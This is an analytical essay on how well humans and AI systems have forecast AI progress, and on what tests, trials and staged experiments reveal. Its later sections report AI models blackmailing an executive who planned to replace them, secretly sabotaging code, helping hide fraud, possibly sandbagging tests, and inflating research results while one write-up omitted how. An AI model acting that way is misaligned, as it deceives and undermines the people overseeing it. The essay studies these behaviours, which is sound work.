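The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of similar people, argued in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. Everyone estimated the risk of human extinction from several causes, and each also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions.

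In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecast. Both groups put the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts don't simply give higher numbers for everything.

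The tournament's forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
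| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The outcomes aren't independent, because all four came largely from the same rapid improvement in language models. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI better. The true combined ratio is probably much nearer to the two-to-four range.

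Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about their own subjects.

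Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks.

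The participants' median forecasts were much more accurate than their individual ones, and may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. But a median can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as expecting too little from AI.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-range results would help show whose long-range forecasts deserve trust. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

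The result shows only that accurate forecasters don't lean towards higher or lower estimates of the risk from AI. If nearly all of them had put it below 0.1%, that would have been some reason to worry less. Since they didn't, someone who wants to follow the best forecasters still doesn't know whether to raise or lower their own estimate. The result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions, because nobody can score the long-range forecasts yet.

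A real link between skill and higher risk estimates could also be hard to detect with so few questions, because a person's accuracy score is partly luck. Suppose skill explains 30% of the variation in scores (an invented figure) and has a correlation of 0.3 with risk estimates. The correlation between scores and risk estimates would then be only about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.3). Among 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction.

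More questions of the same kind might not help much. A year before the results came out, Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in an interview that the people most and least worried about AI had made very similar short-range forecasts (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). Outcomes by 2024 would therefore hardly favor either side. Karger called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right.

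The two groups also agreed fairly closely about when advanced AI would arrive, with the AI experts predicting 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. They disagreed much more about its effects. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. So they disagreed mostly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which no benchmark question tests.

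Tetlock's older research provides little evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for 2100. It mainly covered forecasts that would resolve in one, three or five years, according to *Long range subjective probability* (2016). Even over these periods, experts struggled to beat people from other fields, or simple base rates for things like changes of leader. Popular accounts exaggerated this into the claim that experts do no better than chance.

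Forecasts of extinction also involve much smaller probabilities than most superforecasters have practised with. Karger points out that most research on good forecasting uses questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. Estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on the answer format. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") than when they answered in percentages. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether the tournament participants' forecasts had the same problem. An employee of the institute thought the format probably affected them less, since experts had usually formed a view already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still account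 for the tenfold gap between the two groups.

Both groups may also have been atypical. According to comments on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, as had 9% of the superforecasters. Karger recalls three superforecasters who refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Very worried experts may also have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the danger.

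The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters' forecast by only about 1.1 to one (99% divided by 91%), which would do little to settle the disagreement between the two groups.

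### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey of 421 people covered a shorter period and a very different group. Most respondents read the newsletter or followed it on social media, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. The table compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results and the figures from the end of 2024, or the nearest available.

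| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
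| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast beat an assumption of no change on all five benchmarks and on revenue. It did worse only on public concern, which forecasters expected to be roughly three times the true figure. The result was nearly the opposite in the 2022 tournament, where assuming no change was hard to beat. Much of the difference comes from the choice of questions, since the AI Digest asked mainly about things that were changing fast.

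Epoch AI looked at the explanations some forecasters gave. Many who guessed too low on Cybench had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Forecasters had similar difficulty with biological and chemical weapons, where many did not expect models to become useful to people with only basic training.

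An outdated starting figure explains roughly 40% of the revenue miss. The survey started from $4.7 billion, which included an old estimate for OpenAI, but the correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure. The rest of the miss came from forecasters underestimating how fast the companies would grow.

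These forecasters may have done well because they already believed in rapid progress, which is what happened in 2025. The same beliefs would have led to poor forecasts in a slow year. Their record is still good evidence that people could forecast most benchmarks reasonably well a year ahead. It is much weaker evidence that people can forecast effects on society, since the survey had few questions about those effects and forecasters greatly overestimated some and greatly underestimated others.

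### The record up to late 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a fixed group of forecasters who answer new questions from the Forecasting Research Institute every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the late summer of 2025. The experts included economists, policy researchers, computer scientists and people from the AI industry. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see who changes their mind and, eventually, who was right.

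Todd, who is a member of the panel, compared several of its early forecasts with the results in October 2026:

- In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above average. The best score reached 53% a year before that date.
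- Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Panel members disagreed widely, but even the optimists often underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030. AI was most of the way to that score by the end of 2025.

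The FrontierMath forecasts also differed depending on who was asked. The AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Most LEAP members, asked months later about a date a year further away, expected less than 32%. The two surveys may have counted scores differently, but the AI Digest's newsletter readers probably forecast better than LEAP's carefully chosen panel, which had more recent information.

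Todd's review is less one-sided than its title suggests. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Todd may also have been too optimistic about revenue, which he predicted would reach $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. But even AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within his range, and two were much too slow. Five forecasts are too few to say much about his accuracy, but the panel's misses on capabilities were all in the same direction.

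### Is AI an exception?

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. He writes that the best forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, although formal validation could take several years.

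Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is an anomaly, and there is a reasonable case for this view. About one in 20 events that people correctly give a 5% chance will happen, so anyone who collects only the surprises will find plenty. Forecasting errors also tend to occur together. If a new training method unexpectedly improves models at mathematics, programming and computer use at once, forecasts for a dozen benchmarks will be too low for the same reason. Counting these as 12 separate failures makes bad luck seem a much less likely explanation than it is. An unbiased forecaster would be too low 12 times in a row only once in 4,096 tries if the errors were independent, but about half the time if all 12 depended on the same event.

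But AI progress has surprised forecasters more than once. Jacob Steinhardt ran contests on future benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, and Sarma and colleagues report that the results fell in the far upper tail of the forecasts. Progress then sped up in 2024, which led to the later misses. If the two surprises were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of both was 1%. Some kind of bias is therefore a more likely explanation than bad luck for people who missed both.

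The bias isn't universal. In Steinhardt's contests, the superforecasters from the company Hypermind were furthest off, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus community were the best calibrated. Assuming that things will change slowly works on most questions, as the success of the no-change rule in 2022 shows. The contest results suggest that superforecasters learned this habit from hundreds of questions about politics and economics, and that it made their forecasts on AI benchmarks less accurate.

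Forecasters might also have more to learn about AI than about other subjects. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, another Astral Codex Ten post, contrasts AI with sports, where chance limits even a perfect analyst. Whether AGI is within easy reach may depend little on chance, so someone who understood AI well enough could come close to knowing the answer. If so, better knowledge of AI should help more than better general forecasting technique. The 2022 results partly fit this, since the experts' AI forecasts were too low, but closer than the superforecasters'.

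### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon supply many of these forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model such as ChatGPT or Claude, plus software that leads it through a long research process. It can do some research that people rarely have time for. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

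Testing AI forecasters on questions that have already resolved can be unreliable, because the model may have seen the answers in its training data. To avoid this, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which keeps adding questions about events that have not happened yet. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of 11 analyses up to May, found that most claims that AI matches the best human forecasters came from tests on already resolved questions, and that live tests had not reliably reproduced those results.

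In live tests, AI forecasters have since come much closer to humans. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, meaning that no statistically significant difference remained. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professional human forecasters on the same questions, and hides the humans' answers from the AIs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the humans were ahead.

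| Period | Score of the AI team against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. But the top four individual forecasters were all human, and a team of all 274 AI forecasters scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten, so an average AI forecaster is still a poor substitute for a good human one.

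Some of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. De Neufville, who was sceptical a year earlier and now thinks AI is close to the top humans, works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. Alexander met a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it. On the other side, the company Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that journalists have overlooked important qualifications and that people and AI work best together. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* objects that Alexander is too ready to assume the machines will keep improving at the same rate. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence than any of these because it scores people and AI on the same unresolved questions.

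Most of those questions are about things like next month's gasoline price or how warm March will be. On AI progress, AI forecasters seem to do no better than people. Alexander says that they too have underestimated it every year, and the best human and AI forecasters alike gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem. AI forecasters learn from human writing and rely heavily on historical base rates, so they may well make the same mistake as people for the same reason. When an AI forecaster and a superforecaster agree about AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

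The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI forecasters also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. An example of a conditional question is how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Warnings about AI usually depend on a condition too, such as governments not restricting it. The institute is now testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened.

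### Should forecasters raise their numbers?

Whether the record of past forecasts is a reason to expect faster progress than experts now predict depends first on which forecasts one counts. AI Forecast Ledger gives nearly the opposite impression from Todd. Four of its five predictions missed, and all four expected too much too soon, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon replace radiologists. The one correct prediction was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an event to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

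Both records can be accurate because each covers a skewed sample of forecasts. The ledger collects bold claims, which are more likely to be too bold. Organisers of benchmark surveys tend to choose tests on which AI does badly but might improve, and companies then work hard to improve on those tests. A survey about tasks that AI companies largely ignore might have shown forecasters to be too optimistic. So the past underestimates are a good reason to raise forecasts about well-known benchmarks, but a weaker reason to raise forecasts about AI in general.

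Forecasters may already have corrected for earlier forecasts being too slow. Todd stopped forecasting midway between the slow and fast trends by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first time the LEAP panel returned to a question from its opening survey in 2025, which gave members a chance to revise their forecasts. Speeding up a forecast from late 2026 because forecasts from early 2025 were too slow may therefore correct the same error twice.

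It is usually best to correct a new forecast for only part of a group's past error. Suppose a group has predicted three times that AI would take 12 months to reach some score, and each time it took six. If the group now predicts 12 months again, eight or nine months would be a more sensible forecast than six. Six assumes that the same error will recur in full, but the three misses may have had one cause, which may not last. If the group has already shortened its own forecast to seven months, it may need no further correction.

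Forecasts of AI's effects on society have erred in both directions. Forecasters underestimated revenue and the use of AI at work, overestimated public concern, and were about right on GDP and jobs. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people built excellent reputations by taking trends in AI capabilities seriously, but that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens. These are harder to predict, and the same people have a worse record on them. This seems right, so even if someone predicted every benchmark result of the past two years, their forecasts on questions such as whether governments will restrict AI should get only limited extra weight.

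Correcting the 2022 superforecasters' predictions of AI progress would not necessarily bring their estimate of extinction risk close to the AI experts' estimate. The superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060, so they must have thought there was at least a 50% chance of it by 2100. If AI could cause extinction only after reaching that level, becoming certain that it would arrive by 2100 could by itself at most double their estimate, from 0.38% to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. An earlier arrival might raise the risk further by leaving less time to make such systems safe, or by giving them more years in which to do harm. How much further depends on how dangerous advanced AI would be, which none of the 38 resolved questions measured.

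## Tests, experiments and incidents involving present systems

Experiments on current AI systems can inform long-range forecasts about future systems, which can't be tested yet. One clear case can prove that a behavior is possible, such as a model deceiving its developers. A measurement can show how large an effect is now. If an argument for a forecast depends on several assumptions, an experiment can show that one of them is false, at least for current systems.

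### From capability to harm

Predicting an effect on society from a laboratory result requires several further claims, and each needs its own evidence. People often skip these claims, as in "AI can hack, so it will bring down the power grid".

| Claim | Typical evidence | What links it to the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do it | A success in a test with good tools and plenty of tries | Someone asks for it or creates the situation, and safeguards don't stop it |
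| AI does it when prompted | A staged scenario | Similar situations come up in real work |
| AI does it in ordinary use | Trials with real users, company logs, incident reports | It happens often or severely enough, and defences fail |
| AI causes harm at scale | Statistics on deaths, losses or jobs | |

The same steps apply to benefits. A model that can write a good contract won't make lawyers more productive if they have to check every line.

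Evidence for one claim in the table supports the next only to the extent that the two are linked. But a negative result near the top can undermine everything below it. If AI can't help an amateur do something dangerous, there is no need to estimate how many amateurs would try. That conclusion holds only until a better model comes out, which in recent years has meant a few months.

### METR's trial of coding tools

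The best-known experiment on AI and productivity is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects where they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

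The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Outside experts predicted larger cuts: 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning researchers. After finishing, the programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

The study had only 16 programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from tasks taking 2% longer to 39% longer, so the true effect could have been close to zero, but it is very unlikely to have been close to the saving that everyone predicted. The setting also matters because these programmers knew their projects extremely well, which probably left AI less to contribute than it would have for a newcomer. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards.

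The finding about self-report is probably more important than the slowdown. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the programmers thought it had taken 80. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, a task they say takes a quarter of the time with AI really takes about three eighths. But nobody knows whether the factor is the same for other people and newer tools, and a large saving may be easier to judge than a small loss.

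Self-reports can still be useful for measuring change. If people always overestimate their speed by a factor of 1.5, a survey will overstate the level every year but give roughly the right growth rate. Researchers would need to repeat the trial from time to time to check that the factor is stable.

### Why METR had trouble repeating it

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial gave an unreliable signal, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

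Some programmers refused to take part in METR's (2026) experiment, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

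Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time for 40% of tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all tasks are equally long, it saves 20% overall. But if programmers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps, even a perfectly run trial of the remaining tasks will find a saving of only 12.5%.

METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true benefit. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and estimates speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and programmers. Its higher estimates are deliberately biased towards large benefits, to test how much selection might have lowered the measured speed-up.

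In November 2026 METR piloted a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, which randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone spent eight hours of active work trying to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

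| Trial | Comparison | Result | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AI against no AI | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| Late 2025, original programmers | AI against no AI | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, new programmers | AI against no AI | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |
| November 2026 pilot | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | About 45% less time | |

The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. METR could repeat it with each new model and multiply the gains together, but someone would still need to compare one of the models with a group that has no AI. The pilot also used only one task, which had a clear measure of success, and AI tends to do best on tasks like that.

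Researchers can also measure output, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. But AI tends to make code easier to write, so people may write code that they wouldn't have bothered with earlier. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

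### How fast the results age

Critics of AI still cite the 19% slowdown, which was good evidence about experts using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is very weak evidence about the tools those experts use now. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown about 32-fold in the 20 months from April 2025 to December 2026.

Other low scores have become outdated just as quickly. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that the score on PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can train other models, rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in roughly six months. In another test, reported by Human Progress, AI agents attempt freelance projects, such as building web apps, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Fable 5 later succeeded on 16.1%.

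Fable 5 still failed on more than four fifths of the freelance projects, which should matter to anyone deciding whether to replace a designer this month. But for a forecast about 2030, the growth from 2.5% to 16.1% is more informative than either number. Anyone who cites a test of AI should at least give the model's name and the date.

Findings about people age more slowly. Programmers' difficulty in judging their own speed probably didn't disappear when a new model came out.

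### Can AI invent a training method?

Forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI systems doing AI research, including coming up with new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of whether they can come up with such ideas. Epoch AI picked a recent paper that introduced a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two AI models that had never seen the paper then tried to invent a method as good. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

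GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after accounting for the fact that it made training much slower. A more generous reading gives 35%. Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and the transcripts show that both recognised the repeats would have this effect. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. A company that used such an AI researcher would have to pay people to check all the AI's work, which would use up part of the time saved.

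The main result shows that these models can't reliably make a discovery of this size on demand, but it doesn't show that they are worse than a typical researcher. Epoch AI picked the human method after it had been published as a success, and most research ideas don't work. If only one in 20 competent human teams with the same budget would have found something as good (an invented figure), two teams chosen at random would both fail about 90% of the time.

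The follow-up results count more heavily against the models. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before the write-up was finished, and both seem to have known the human method from their training data. Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried but gave up after discouraging results. Neither matched the original paper. A good human researcher who knew the method could presumably have reproduced it, so these models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them.

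Failure on this test should lower confidence in an early date, but only slightly, because almost everyone expected the models of mid-2026 to fail. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. To illustrate with invented numbers, failure might have had a 70% chance if that forecast is right and a 95% chance if such a system is ten years away. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would then give the earlier date about a 42% chance.

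The result is also compatible with AI speeding up research a great deal, because people can have the ideas while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

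CRUX, a Princeton project, got a similar result using a different method. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how CRUX had researchers grade papers written by AI agents, and the researchers rejected them. The project's members wrote down their predictions before the runs, so their expectations can be compared with the result.

Epoch AI plans to repeat its test, but each round will need a new human paper because new models will probably have been trained on the last one. The new paper's discovery may be easier or harder to match, so a rise from 15% to 50% could come from better models or from an easier discovery.

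### What a failed test leaves open

A model that passes a fair test has the ability being tested, but a failure shows only that the model couldn't do the task with the instructions, tools and time it was given. Test results therefore give a lower limit on what the model can do.

The software used to run a model can greatly change its test score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public questions of one ARC benchmark with the official software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions too. MINT Research reports that the same model scored 38.3%, and produced only a sixth as much text, when testers kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of cutting it. The first score therefore partly reflected the software as well as the model's ability to reason about new problems.

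A model might do badly on a test on purpose if it has learned that a high score on a dangerous skill leads to restrictions. People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so a test on launch day can understate what the model will do a year later, even if nobody changes it.

When a test fails to find an ability, that is some evidence that the model lacks it, and stronger evidence if the testers tried hard. Suppose a test would detect an ability 60% of the time if the model had it, and would never give a false positive. One failure should then lower the estimated probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 29%. If the test would detect it 95% of the time, one failure should lower the estimate from 50% to 5%. Testers seldom publish these detection rates, but they could estimate them by checking how often their methods find abilities that a model is already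 known to have.

Passing scores can also mislead, mostly because of cheating and disputed marking. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on METR's scoring choices.

### Two surprises in biology

In two studies of biological risk, forecasters made opposite mistakes. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would reach various abilities. Most expected that it would take until after 2030 for AI to match a team of top virologists on a written test about problems in laboratory experiments. In April 2025, months after the survey, testers found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so.

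This mistake may have come partly from misjudging what AI could already do. Nobody had compared the latest models with the expert teams when the forecasters answered, so some of them may have predicted that a result was years away when models had nearly reached it. A forecaster with a good sense of how fast AI improves will still be wrong if their view of its current abilities is out of date.

The other study tested whether AI would help novices in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of tasks, and randomly chose which of them could use AI as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people beforehand, which they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

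| Group | Forecast, internet only | Forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual rates correspond to about five people without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out that AI doubled a beginner's chances, but they do rule out a rate near 27%. The virologists did worst, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine what a beginner doesn't know. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the superforecasters did worse on AI.

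Together, the studies suggest that forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated what people would achieve with it. These results are compatible because AI's ability differs from its effect when people use it. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, so its result, like METR's, will become outdated.

These results have barely changed people's estimates of the danger. In the earlier study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI then matched them, yet forecasters in the later study, who were asked mostly the same question, again gave a median of 0.3%. They were different people and their definition was slightly broader, so this doesn't prove inconsistency. But it seems people found the milestone more alarming before AI passed it than afterwards.

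After learning that AI hadn't helped the novices, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a later trial were to find that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and the median was 0.7%. Parry and colleagues thus recorded in advance how much a future result should change the estimate, which is rare.

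Converting a test result into an estimate of deaths takes many more assumptions. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a rise in risk from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per event, so the total depends as much on how bad an epidemic would be as on what AI can do. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, with high uncertainty.

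### Staged tests of unwanted behavior

Some researchers test AI models in fictional situations that might lead them to misbehave. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed an executive's plan to replace the model and a secret that it could use against him. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and several models from other developers did so in about 80% or more. Anthropic calls such behavior "agentic misalignment".

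The case for taking this seriously is that the models resorted to blackmail without being told to, and many did so despite direct instructions not to. The model didn't misbehave when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict between its goal and the company's, so the researchers had identified something about the cause. Finding this in a simulation also does much less harm than finding it in a real company. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, partly through retraining described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026).

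One objection to this evidence is that the researchers constructed the scenario. They deliberately blocked the harmless options, for example by making the executive's superiors unreachable, and Anthropic says that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. A model given a scenario with a secret, a deadline and one remaining option may simply be continuing the story in the most obvious way.

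It has been hard to establish whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. When Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether the situation was real, Claude misbehaved more often if it concluded that the situation was real. That counts against the idea that models were only playing along with a test. But the follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found that the model most prone to secret sabotage, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also most often said it might be in a test. Across its 20 runs, Gemini committed sabotage about as often when it voiced this suspicion (seven of 12 runs) as when it did not (four of eight).

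The follow-up staged other kinds of misconduct, including secretly changing code and helping a user to hide fraud. Lynch and colleagues say they went looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, which makes the frequencies hard to use. Researchers who keep searching until something goes wrong would probably find an example whether models were slightly or seriously unsafe, so the likelihood ratio for finding one is close to 1. Low rates can mislead too, because the scenario may have been tuned to a different model. Ten of the models never secretly sabotaged the work in 20 runs each, but a model that does so 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never doing it in 20 runs.

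To get from a staged result to ordinary use, one has to know how often the situation arises:

incidents = number of uses × share of uses that resemble the scenario × rate of misbehavior in it

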